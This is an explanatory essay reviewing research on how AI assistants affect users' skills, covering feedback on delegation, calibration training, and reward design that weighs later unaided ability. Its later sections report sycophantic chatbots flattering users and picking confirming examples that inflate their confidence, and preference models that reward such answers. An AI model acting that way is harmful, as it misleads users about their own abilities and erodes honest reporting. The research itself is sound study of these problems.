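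An AI model and a rule-based check of the numbers in the chat classified each problem by the most help the person had requested. For the problem (1/2 ÷ 3/5) − 1/9, the levels and points would be:

| Most help requested | Example | Points for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Solves it alone | 10 |
| Guided help | Asks how to start | 10 |
| Intermediate result | Asks for the value of 1/2 ÷ 3/5 | 5 |
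| Complete answer | Asks for the final answer | 1 |

People outside the points scheme earned 10 points for any correct answer. The points had no cash value.

After each problem, people in the feedback groups saw a short message, which the same AI model that ran the assistant wrote from their chat record. It had three parts, illustrated here with invented wording:

- **How they used the assistant:** "You asked for the answer before writing anything down."
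- **What that meant for their practice:** "You followed the method on the page but didn't have to choose the steps."
- **Something to notice:** "When the division became a multiplication, was that what you expected?"

A bar next to the message showed where the problem fell between "All with you" and "Mostly the assistant".

Maier and colleagues instructed the model not to praise people, say whether their answers were right, or suggest that they use the assistant less. Otherwise, people might have asked for fewer answers just to please the researchers. People may still have guessed from the bar what the researchers hoped for, but a wish to please would not by itself raise scores on the unaided test.

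### What the feedback and the points changed

The averages for each group were:

| Group | Complete answers requested | Correct during practice | Correct on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 78% | 64% |

The first two columns of figures leave out the first practice problem, because people had not yet received any feedback. To estimate the effect of feedback, Maier and colleagues compared the two AI groups that received it with the two that did not. They estimated the effect of points in the same way:

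| | Odds ratio for requesting a complete answer (95% interval) | Odds ratio for a correct unaided answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 0.47 (0.22 to 1.00) | 1.51 (0.98 to 2.33) |
| Points | 0.66 (0.31 to 1.40) | 0.76 (0.50 to 1.18) |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means no effect. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly has odds of 1, and multiplying those odds by 1.51 raises the chance to about 60 per cent. The average gain across everyone was smaller, about five percentage points, or roughly a third of a question on a six-question test. This was partly because many people got every test question right or every one wrong.

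The evidence for feedback is encouraging but borderline. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. The p-values were 0.026 for requests for answers and 0.030 for test scores, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Two-sided tests, which also allow for the possibility that feedback does harm, would double them to 0.052 and 0.060. The confidence intervals are two-sided, so one reaches 1 and the other includes it. A second analysis, based on each person's average, gave stronger evidence that feedback reduced requests but about the same evidence on test scores.

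Feedback did not stop people from asking for complete answers. About 38 per cent of people with feedback alone did so at least once, compared with 39 per cent of those with AI only. But after asking for one, people with feedback asked for another on the next problem 56 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for people without it. If this exploratory result holds up, feedback makes people less likely to repeat a request for the whole answer.

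It is less clear how the feedback improved test scores. It reduced requests for complete answers by only about half a problem out of nine. Maier and colleagues found that people who asked for more answers did worse on the test, but by a rough calculation from their figures, this reduction would explain only about half of the improvement. Even that estimate assumes asking for answers caused the lower scores, but weaker students may have asked more often. The rest of the improvement could be chance, or people may have benefited from an extra pause after each solution. No group saw a neutral message of the same length, which would have tested whether the pause helped.

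The points scheme discouraged people from using the assistant. They asked for help on 77 per cent as many problems as people with AI only, although hints carried no penalty. When they used it, they asked for the complete answer on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 51 per cent for people with feedback alone. These results favour feedback, but they don't rule out rewards. In the analysis of each person's average, the reduction in requests for answers under the points scheme narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0501), and a cash reward might have had a larger effect.

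### Friction before full answers

The AI-only group did slightly worse on the unaided test than people who had practised without AI, but the difference was not significant (odds ratio 0.80, 95 per cent interval 0.42 to 1.51). The interval is wide enough to include considerable harm. Still, the gap was smaller than in the earlier experiments with fractions and with Turkish students.

Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because people had to ask explicitly for a complete answer. Fewer than 40 per cent of the AI-only group ever did, whereas 61 per cent of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' second experiment said they had mainly asked for answers. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require randomly assigning some people an assistant that gives complete answers without being asked.

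A coding agent could add similar friction by explaining where a bug might be and then asking whether the programmer wants to look for it or get the complete fix. This would delay her by a few seconds when she is in a hurry. She could also learn to write "just fix it" in every request, and then the friction would no longer prompt her to think.

Feedback also did not measurably improve people's judgement of themselves. Their predicted scores were no more accurate, and their confidence was no better a guide to which of their answers were right. This is unsurprising because the messages never included whether their answers were right. If the programmer learns that she delegated nine faults in a row, she knows that she has not practised, but she still doesn't know whether she could find the tenth herself. To find out, she would have to predict how well she would do and then try it.

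### Making people think before they accept help

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt people before they accept an AI's advice, to make them think about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists or consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three such interventions with AI advice that came only with an explanation.

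Such interruptions can reduce people's reliance on wrong advice, though they cause some frustration. Reducing that reliance is different from protecting a skill. In the fractions experiment, the assistant's answers were correct, but people who accepted them could still miss out on practice. A forcing function that helps someone reject a bad answer may therefore do little for her unaided performance. It is more likely to help if it makes her do part of the work, as when a doctor records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

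People can also get better at asking for help without learning more of the subject. Roll, Aleven and colleagues (2011), in *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system*, added feedback on poor help requests to a geometry program. They found that the feedback improved how students sought help in two studies, with 58 and 67 students. In the larger study, the improvement carried over to new material during the following month, after the feedback had stopped. But Aleven, Roll and colleagues (2016) report in *Help Helps, but only so Much* that using help more deliberately did not improve learning outcomes.

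A newer system, *HelpCoach* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2026), has shown some benefit for learning. It extends a chatbot by rating each question before the student sends it. A good question names both the piece of knowledge the student needs and the kind of help she wants, such as a hint or a similar example. If the question is vague, HelpCoach asks her to revise it and suggests options based on her code and the conversation.

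Jin and colleagues trained 40 students to ask specific questions, then randomly gave half of them HelpCoach for two web-programming tasks. On a six-question test right afterwards, the HelpCoach group had gained an average of 1.9 points and the other group 1.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A week later, the HelpCoach group's average gain was still 1.9 points, while the other group's had fallen to 0.3.

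This is rare evidence that prompting people to think about their requests can help them retain what they learn. But the study was small, only 17 of the HelpCoach users and 13 of the others returned, and they took the same test each time. The reason for the result is also uncertain. HelpCoach users did not receive more narrowly targeted answers, because the chatbot often gave more help than students asked for. Jin and colleagues suggest that working out what to ask may itself have helped them learn.

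### Wrong and repetitive messages

Feedback on delegation depends on classifying users' requests accurately. Maier and colleagues' classifier matched the intended label in all 198 dialogues held back for testing, but these were synthetic. One of its rules could also lead an assistant to tell users that they had handed over a problem they had solved themselves. If someone solved a problem on paper and asked the assistant only whether 13/18 was right, the classifier would count this as requesting the complete answer. It would count the same question as guided help if they had typed out their working.

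HelpCoach's classifier was about 83 per cent accurate on each of its two judgements. HelpCoach prompted students to revise 40 per cent of their questions, which Jin and colleagues think may have been too often. One student complained that it flagged words like "it" even when the previous message made the meaning clear. Classifying requests to a coding agent would probably be harder, because one request can involve dozens of steps and there may be no agreed solution to compare them with.

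Even accurate messages can become easy to ignore. An earlier classroom version of HelpCoach showed guidance on every other message, and some students found it annoying. One said it was useful for a few turns but soon became repetitive. Participants in Maier and colleagues' study saw feedback only within one short session, so no one knows whether it would still affect them after months of daily use.

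An agent could reduce this problem by commenting only occasionally, and only on skills the programmer has chosen to keep. She might want a message when the agent has diagnosed five payment faults in a row, but she doesn't need one each time it converts data between formats.

### Pleasing the meter

When a measure affects people's rewards, they may try to improve their score without doing more of the work. One participant in the fractions experiment asked for help in the right direction to "easily earn 5 points", although a hint would have left all 10 available. Another used the assistant as a calculator to multiply 18 by 21 and then simplify 140/378. The classifier counted this as requesting an intermediate result, which was worth half the points.

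*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that required each of about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its AI assistant. The number of queries per employee clustered around 200, and 31 per cent of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. After the company changed its incentives and lowered the target to 100, queries fell by 30 per cent. About nine-tenths of the drop was in queries that were repeated or unrelated to work.

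Amazon displayed its developers' AI use on internal leader boards but removed them after the Financial Times reported that some staff were automating unnecessary tasks to climb the rankings, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026). The figures officially played no part in performance reviews, but The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* reports that one employee said managers looked at them anyway.

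These employers encouraged people to use AI more. If an employer instead rewarded staff for delegating less, some would probably move their requests to a private chatbot, where the meter could not record them. The Irish Times reports that Microsoft made AI use a core measure in appraisals. If the programmer were judged that way, she would have good reason to ignore a message about how much she delegates.

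Monitoring may also discourage useful requests, since a student who is afraid of looking incompetent might stop asking even for hints. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a system that gives teachers AI-written summaries of students' chats instead of the full logs. The paper acknowledges that the summaries may be inaccurate and that it did not test whether students ask for less help when a teacher can see them.

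It is probably safest to show the record only to the user and attach no reward to it. An employer who needs to know whether the programmer can find a payment fault without the agent should give her paid time to try, because even an accurate count of her requests would not show whether she can.

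## Feedback that corrects users' estimates of their own skill

When a programmer attempts a task without the agent, she finds out how well she does alone. If she writes down beforehand how well she expects to do, she also learns how far to trust her estimates, which she relies on when deciding whether to delegate.

### Predict, attempt, compare

The procedure has four steps:

1. The programmer reads short descriptions of ten faults that a colleague has planted in a copy of the shop, and predicts how many she will find alone.
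2. She looks for them without the agent.
3. She sees her result beside her prediction: "You expected to find 8 and found 5."
4. She repeats the exercise later with new faults.

The prediction has to be in writing because people misremember their predictions. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, asked people to recall a prediction they had made before a memory task. On average, the recalled predictions had shifted 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the group, towards people's actual scores. Someone who relies on memory will therefore tend to think her prediction was more accurate than it was.

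Nothing a programmer sees during ordinary work with an agent can replace trying the task without it as a way to judge her own skill. The agent's finished fix works whether or not she could have written it, so it isn't evidence that she could. As Koch points out, a novice using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's. A score achieved with the agent reflects both her ability and the agent's, and praise for a good question doesn't show whether she could have answered it.

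### Scoring honest confidence

She could also state how confident she is of finding each fault. The Brier score, a common way to mark such forecasts, penalises the square of the error:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if she finds the fault and 0 if she doesn't. Suppose her true chance is 60 per cent. These are her expected penalties if she exaggerates and if she is honest:

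- Stating 90 per cent: 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33
- Stating 60 per cent: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

If p is her true chance and r is the chance she states, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Her answer doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when r equals p. Statisticians call a rule proper if people do best under it by stating what they believe.

Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the size of the error rather than its square, she would expect to lose 0.48 by honestly stating 60 per cent but only 0.40 by claiming to be certain.

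The Brier score also depends on how hard the tasks are. A forecaster who has a 95 per cent chance of success and reports it honestly has an expected penalty of about 0.05, compared with 0.24 for the programmer. The programmer could therefore improve her score by choosing easier faults, without getting any better at estimating her own skill.

A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to report their confidence honestly, but it doesn't teach them whether that confidence is accurate. If the programmer believes her chance is 90 per cent, stating 90 per cent looks like her best choice. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites research in which neither proper scoring rules nor simply learning the right answers improved calibration, the match between people's stated confidence and how often they are right.

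The paper's own experiment gave a similar result. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images, seeing the correct answer after each, then practised with an AI, and finally judged 120 images without answers or AI. A better Brier score in the final test gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus. In two of the three groups, calibration was no better in the final test than at the start.

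A single answer is weak evidence of whether a user's confidence was accurate. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of an answer and gets it wrong may still have made a reasonable estimate. Users may learn more from predicting how many of several items they will get right and comparing that number with their score.

### Five rounds of practice

Ngai and Gilbert tested that kind of feedback. Their participants dragged numbered circles off a screen in order and had to remember to drag certain special circles to a particular side. In the main task they could rely on memory, which earned 10 points for each special circle, or set reminders, which earned fewer points but almost guaranteed success. Beforehand, everyone practised from memory for five rounds, with five special circles in each.

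In the first experiment, with 164 people, half predicted their percentage before each practice round and then saw it beside their actual result. When everyone next predicted how they would do in the main task, people with this training were off by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 26 for the others. The second experiment divided 416 people into four equal groups to see which part of the training mattered:

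| Practice rounds | Average error before the main task | Average error after it |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions or feedback | 25 points | 22 points |
| Predictions only | 28 points | 19 points |
| Predictions and results | 18 points | 16 points |
| Predictions, results and a statement that they had over- or underestimated | 19 points | 17 points |

Making predictions did not help before the main task unless people also saw their results. Spelling out the direction of their error added nothing.

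People with the full training also chose better between memory and reminders than people without it, although the effect was small (0.26 standard deviations). This is the most useful result for the programmer, who has a similar choice between her own skill and the agent's. Ngai and Gilbert describe an earlier experiment that improved people's estimates without changing their choices. They think theirs succeeded partly because participants could earn a bonus for a good score.

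The results above measure the size of each person's error regardless of its direction, a measure Ngai and Gilbert had not registered in advance for either experiment. They had planned to test whether training reduced people's average bias, and in the second experiment it did not. The unregistered measure is still sensible, because feedback should raise some people's estimates and lower others', and these changes cancel out in an average. It also gave similar results in both experiments. But the training and testing took place in one session on one task, so the experiments don't show whether the improvement lasted or carried over to other tasks.

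One comparison may not be enough. Ngai and Gilbert cite a study in which showing people a single comparison between two blocks of tests improved their estimates for only one of four mental abilities.

### Whether better estimates last and transfer

*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* offers the most hopeful evidence that training people to judge their own accuracy on one task helps them on others. Over eight sessions, people made fine visual judgements and rated their confidence. One group got feedback on how accurate its judgements were, and the other on how well its confidence matched its accuracy. The second group's confidence became a better guide to its performance, and this carried over to new images and to a memory test. Ngai and Gilbert note that other researchers have criticised these findings. Even if the findings hold, they may not extend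 to work such as debugging a payment system, which is very different from recognising a word from a list.

Good calibration just after training may not last either. In *The effects of procedural and conceptual knowledge on visual learning*, people were overconfident about new tasks before training and showed no significant bias straight afterwards. At a delayed test they were again overconfident about new tasks but underestimated themselves on tasks meant to measure retention. A single figure for the programmer's self-assessment bias could therefore mislead her if she applied it to a different kind of fault or relied on it months later.

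The timing of the prediction matters too. In 1991, Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky found that when people waited a few minutes after studying a word pair, they predicted much more accurately whether they would remember it. Right after studying a pair, people still have the answer in mind, so almost everything seems memorable. The programmer should likewise wait until the agent's explanation is off her screen before predicting how well she could repeat a diagnosis.

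### Learning from a cautious AI

In the blood-cell experiment, calibration did improve in the group that saw cautious probabilities, which understated how reliable the AI was. All three groups had practised with the same AI, which was right 94 per cent of the time. One of the other groups saw only its verdicts, and the other saw probabilities that matched its accuracy, most of them close to 0 or 100 per cent.

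Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The typical gap between the probabilities they stated and how often they were right fell from roughly 25 percentage points to 20. At the start, participants were right about 70 per cent of the time, yet almost half the probabilities they gave were either 10 per cent or less, or 90 per cent or more. The cautious AI seems to have made people's answers less extreme in general, but they did not become better than the other groups at telling the cells apart.

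An agent that understates its confidence might help an overconfident programmer, but it could make one who already doubts herself more doubtful. It also causes problems during real work, when a programmer needs to know how far to trust the agent's diagnosis. If the agent was right 94 per cent of the time but sounded 70 per cent sure, she would check too much. It seems better for the agent to state its confidence accurately and to use separate exercises to correct the programmer's confidence in herself. Even then, the agent's confidence may influence hers. In an experiment that Koch describes, feedback during the task only partly reduced the effect of an AI's confidence on people's confidence in themselves.

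### Explaining an answer back

A quicker check is to ask the user to explain the AI's answer in her own words. Daniela da Silva Fernandes, who worked on the law-school experiments, suggested in Aalto University's announcement that AI could make users "face their illusion of knowledge" by asking them to explain their reasoning, but the experiments did not test this.

Eleftheriou and colleagues ran the closest test with AI users. One of their four systems used what they call future-self explanations, and its users made about one explanation of their own per task. After studying an academic concept, these users rated their understanding at 4.32 out of 5 and scored 2.36 out of 3 on a graded question. People with a standard chatbot rated their understanding higher, at 4.65, but scored only 1.90. On a 0–100 scale, ratings exceeded scores by about 4 points with the explanations and 28 with the chatbot.

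That comparison is rough, because a rating of understanding is not a prediction of a score. The explainers' higher score could also be due to chance (p = 0.07 after correction for multiple tests). On the logic puzzle, a different system that gave guided hints produced the only clear gain over the chatbot.

Asking people to explain their reasoning may mostly improve their explanations. In *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026), students practised calculus for 60 minutes, and one group explained its reasoning in its own words and got feedback from an AI. This group later gave better explanations on unfamiliar problems, but its overall learning gains were no larger than the other students'. It also received more feedback than the comparison group, so explaining may not have been the only cause of its better explanations.

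Explaining an agent's fix back to it is quick enough to do during ordinary work, and a programmer who can't say why a fix stops duplicate charges has found a gap in her understanding. If she can explain it, she may still be unable to find the next fault, because following a diagnosis is easier than making one. After explaining the fix, she could predict whether she would find a similar fault alone, then test that prediction on one a week later.

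### When feedback becomes a crutch

Research on movement suggests that people may come to depend on feedback. According to the guidance hypothesis, feedback after every attempt improves performance during practice but worsens it once the feedback stops. In *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, a mid-1980s report to the US Army, Schmidt and Shapiro suggested that people who rely on feedback fail to learn features of the task that they need later. Someone learning to shoot who is told where every shot landed may never learn to feel when she has pulled the trigger badly.

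The best-known evidence comes from Winstein and Schmidt (1990), whose participants learned to move a lever in a set pattern. In one experiment, people who got feedback on half their attempts remembered the movement better on a later test than people who got feedback on every attempt. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007), in *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?*, put this advantage at 0.67 standard deviations among 58 people, but also note that another of Winstein and Schmidt's experiments found no harm from constant feedback.

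Later evidence is much less favourable. Marschall and colleagues combined 40 studies and found the predicted pattern only in certain laboratory tasks, after extensive practice, and when people were adjusting the force or timing of a movement they already knew. In *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021) analysed 61 papers covering 2,228 people. They found no significant effect of reducing feedback, during practice or later, and judged the studies far too small to settle the question.

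*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, which probably covers many of the same experiments, estimated that less frequent feedback improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations on delayed tests and 0.06 on immediate ones. The guidance hypothesis depends on this difference between delayed and immediate tests, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

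Experiments have produced conflicting results about how much feedback is best. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, people got feedback on none, a third, 67 per cent or all of their attempts at a balancing task, and only the 67 per cent group improved. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learning a complex arm movement remembered it better with feedback on every attempt than on half of them. That paper suggests that constant feedback does harm mainly on simple tasks, where people can manage without it. Debugging is not simple, so this research gives no strong reason to withhold results from the programmer.

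It does suggest that she doesn't need feedback on every attempt, because reducing feedback rarely did harm. The risk of dependence is probably greater if the agent gives her its estimate of her ability before she makes her own, because she could repeat its figure each time and never learn to judge her ability herself.

### How many tasks, and how often

Small tests give noisy results. Suppose the programmer can find 60 per cent of a certain kind of fault. More than 95 per cent of the time, her score will fall within these ranges:

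| Faults attempted | Likely number found |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 9 |
| 25 | 10 to 20 |
| 100 | 50 to 70 |

If a user expects to find seven faults out of ten and finds five, she may have been unlucky. Even if she did average seven, she would find five or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. It takes still more attempts to measure whether she is more confident about the faults she finds than the ones she misses, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that estimates of one person's calibration often need 100 or more.

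If each fault took an afternoon and she practised once a month, 25 faults would take about two years, and her skill could change a lot in that time. She could collect results faster from shorter exercises, such as reading a log and naming the part of the system that failed, and might fit ten into an hour. But these exercises leave out the long search through unfamiliar code, so she should still attempt a whole fault now and then.

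The agent could reasonably begin with several sets of short exercises, showing the result after each set. Ngai and Gilbert's participants improved after five rounds, even though each round's result was based on only five circles. The agent could then combine results across sets and comment only when the programmer's estimate is off by more than, say, two faults in ten. Marschall and colleagues describe this method in sport, where a golfer hears about a putt only if it misses the target distance by more than 10 per cent. A golfer who hears nothing can infer that the putt was close enough, and the programmer could infer the same about her estimate.

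The test should come some time after the agent last helped her with the same kind of fault, since she will not have a fresh explanation to draw on in an emergency. She could take it during the sessions she already sets aside for practice without AI.

### People who underestimate themselves

Many users will find they are better than they thought. On average, people underestimated their memory in both of Ngai and Gilbert's experiments, and those who predicted their scores in the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues also guessed too low. Low confidence can also lead to needless delegation. In Ngai and Gilbert's second experiment, less confident people used more reminders than others with equally good reasons to use them. Seeing "You expected to find 4 and found 7" encourages an underconfident user and may also persuade her to do more herself.

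A badly chosen test could confirm her doubts. Ngai and Gilbert cite an experiment in which harder practice or negatively worded feedback lowered people's confidence and made them set more reminders, although their memory was no worse. The first faults she attempts should therefore be typical of her work rather than the worst her colleague can think of.

The agent can show the two numbers without comment, because people in the second experiment did as well when they saw only the numbers as when they were also told that they had overestimated themselves. It can leave out comparisons with colleagues, which don't help the user decide what she can do alone. After a low score, it should show her which faults she missed, so she knows what to practise.

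### Flattering and inaccurate feedback

Feedback can correct users' estimates of their own skill only if it is honest. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which is one reason chatbots tend to agree with users and flatter them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that short conversations with flattering chatbots made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence. People also considered these chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased, so they may not notice when to discount the praise.

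An AI can mislead people without praising them or saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three had to be even. Someone who guesses that the numbers go up by two might next see 8-10-12, which fits both her guess and the real rule, so it can't show her that she is wrong.

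Suppose she thinks the two rules equally likely, and 8-10-12 is one of 10 possible sets under her rule but one of 100 under the real one. (These figures are invented.) If she assumes that the AI picked the set without regard to her guess, she should now be 91 per cent sure of her rule:

(0.5 × 1/10) / (0.5 × 1/10 + 0.5 × 1/100) = 0.91

But if the AI chose the example to fit her guess, the example makes her more confident without giving her any evidence that she is right.

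When the examples were even numbers chosen without regard to people's guesses, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule. With ordinary GPT-5.1, which had no special instructions about examples, 5.9 per cent did, and participants' confidence rose about as much as it did with a deliberately sycophantic chatbot. When a chatbot was told to praise people, 11.8 per cent found the rule, which was no worse than with ordinary GPT-5.1. This suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the tone.

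The same thing could happen if an agent chose the programmer's tests. If she says she is good at debugging payment retries and the agent tests her only on those, she will do well and conclude that she is good at debugging in general. Someone else should draw up the list of faults, or the agent should choose faults from the list at random.

Flattery does not always lead to worse decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people 30 kinds of problem, such as dividing money or forecasting share prices. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported what a person was already inclined to do. Yet talking to the AI moved people away from their first inclination on average, and made them slightly more accurate on problems with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think the AI's useful information outweighed its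 bias.

People also became more confident that they had made the best decision. That confidence may have been justified, since the AI helped them, but it isn't evidence that they would decide better alone. A test of unaided skill also differs from advice because the result is the only useful information it provides, so nothing else in the test can make up for a biased result.

Lenient marking would distort that result. If the programmer finds five faults out of ten and the agent accepts two of her five wrong answers, she sees a score of seven. Her prediction of eight then looks nearly right, and she learns to trust an estimate that is three too high. Planted faults reduce this problem because the colleague knows where each one is and can write down the answers in advance. For work without a single right answer, such as an essay, readers who don't know the writer's prediction would be safer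 markers than the AI she works with.

Users' approval is a poor way to check whether an agent's feedback is honest. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an AI designed to be objective 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most flattering version 4.47. They also rated the objective AI below the ordinary version, which did not differ significantly from the flattering ones. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that people did not want an AI more sycophantic than the usual kind and considered such an AI less useful. Users may therefore not push companies towards ever more flattery, but they may well give lower ratings to an agent that tells them they found five faults rather than eight.

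## Training assistants for users' long-term ability, and who decides

Developers train their models on user ratings, so a low rating for honest feedback, or for a hint instead of a fix, affects more than one conversation.

### What the reward leaves out

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to train assistants. People give feedback on a model's answers, and developers use it to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like. They then train the assistant to write answers that the preference model scores highly. Developers can also reward coding agents for finished programs that pass tests.

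Suppose the programmer asks why the shop sometimes sends a payment request twice. If the agent gives her a complete fix, it passes the tests within a minute and she approves it. A hint might take her half an hour to follow up. The hint might also let her find a similar fault alone next month, but neither her rating nor the test results would reflect that. Training therefore doesn't favor the hint, and it discourages hints if she rates the hint lower because of the delay.

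The harm is also hard to see in any one conversation. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, points out that each act of delegation may be reasonable even though many together erode the skill. An agent rewarded for each task separately could do well on every task while its user's skill steadily declines.

*Brainrot* (2026) argues that this kind of training has already made assistants tend to answer at once and at length, even on matters of taste, without asking the user to do anything. Liu and colleagues contrast these assistants with a mentor who notices that a student keeps coming back for solutions and stops to talk about it with the student.

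Sharma and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about what ratings reward. They analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations in which Claude could distort users' beliefs, or make value judgements or personal decisions for them, got a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general.

The researchers also tested a standard preference model on 360 prompts written to elicit such behaviour from an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt. Selecting the answers that the preference model rated highest made little difference to how common harmful answers were. This suggests that its ratings largely didn't depend on whether an answer was harmful in this way, as one would expect if nobody had trained it to penalise such answers. But the study did not measure anyone's skills, and the people who rated conversations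 had no alternative answers for comparison.

### Putting a weight on later ability

A developer could add the missing quantity to the reward:

value = present performance + w × later unaided performance

The weight w sets how much later ability counts. Suppose a complete fix works 95 per cent of the time and leaves the programmer with a 40 per cent chance of solving a similar fault alone next month. With a hint, she succeeds 70 per cent of the time today and has a 60 per cent chance next month. (These figures are invented.) The choice then depends on w:

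| | Today | Alone next month | Value if w = 0 | Value if w = 1 | Value if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete fix | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 1.75 |
| Hint | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 1.90 |

The hint costs 0.25 today and gains 0.20 later, so it is the better choice once w exceeds 0.25/0.20, or 1.25.

The same weight can lead to a different choice in an emergency. If customers are being charged twice and a hint would cut her chance of a timely repair to 20 per cent, hinting would lose 0.75 now for the same later gain. The agent should then hint only if w is above 3.75. With w at 2, it would hint on an ordinary afternoon and supply the fix during the emergency.

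The formula is hard to use because someone has to test the user without the agent weeks later, then work out which of several hundred answers affected the result. Researchers have so far used quicker substitutes.

### Training for learning as well as accuracy

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained software to choose what kind of help to give. Its reward had almost the same form:

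reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later without AI

When λ is 0, only present accuracy counts, and when λ is 1, only learning does. (The programmer's break-even weight of 1.25 corresponds to a λ of about 0.56.)

The task was to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as an overweight cook who wants to become more flexible. The software could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. In the first stage, 142 participants answered questions while the kind of help varied at random. An algorithm then used their results to estimate which kind would earn the most reward in each of 64 situations, which differed in factors such as how well participants had done so far and how much they generally enjoyed hard thinking.

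Buçinca and colleagues tested the resulting policies on 316 people and then on another 964. The policy trained for accuracy raised accuracy in both experiments. In the first, the policy trained for learning beat the accuracy policy on later unaided questions only among people who said they enjoyed hard thinking less, and even for them it did no better than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. In the second, the two policies did not differ significantly on learning, either for these people or for those who enjoyed hard thinking more.

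Buçinca and colleagues suggest two reasons. Every question gave the algorithm information about accuracy, but only a few test questions gave it information about learning. And none of the four kinds of help reliably taught people much. Giving learning more weight can't fix the second problem, because the algorithm can only choose among those four kinds.

The success with accuracy may also be hard to repeat in practice. During training and testing, the software had data on whether each AI recommendation was correct and could withhold the wrong ones. A real system could not do this so reliably, and Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic. Their unaided test came at the end of the same session, so it did not measure retention.

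### Rewarding a coach for the learner's independence

In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) went further by leaving present performance out of the coach's reward. They trained a drone-racing coach that blends its own steering with the learner's. The coach's reward is meant to reflect how well the learner would fly if all help stopped, even though the learner wants a good lap now.

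Calculating that at every moment would take too long, so in training the coach earned its reward by raising the skill of simulated learners. The researchers wrote the rules for how these learners improved, with novices learning mostly from success and more skilled learners gaining more from failure. A coach trained on them will tend to help novices more, whether or not real people learn this way.

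Wang and colleagues then tested it on 33 people, who flew two laps alone, practised for about 40 minutes, and flew two more laps alone. They randomly assigned each person to one of three coaches:

| Coach | Average cut in lap time | Fewer failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for independence | 27.9% | 3.5 |
| Faded its help on a fixed schedule | 11.3% | 2.0 |
| Corrected the learner as little as possible | 6.2% | 1.1 |

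The results favour the new coach, but each group had only 11 people, and the differences between coaches could be due to chance (p-values from 0.09 to 0.16). The study also had no group that practised without a coach, and it didn't test anyone's flying again days later. Even so, this method is the closest of these to what the programmer needs, because its designers chose unaided performance as the goal. Wang and colleagues note that coding agents have no explicit incentive to help their users retain what they learn.

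### Why empowerment is different from skill

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained coding assistants for a different long-term goal, empowerment, which they define as how much a person's next action influences what happens afterwards. Typing an obvious next line of a program gives the person little influence, so the assistant should write the obvious part and stop where the person has a real choice to make.

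The Empower method uses existing programs to estimate where an assistant should stop writing code and hand control back to the user. A language model calculates how probable each next piece of code is, and the assistant learns to write the longest stretch for which the product of these probabilities stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.50. The first three multiply to 0.84, but including the fourth lowers the product to 0.42, so the assistant would write three pieces and leave the fourth to the user.

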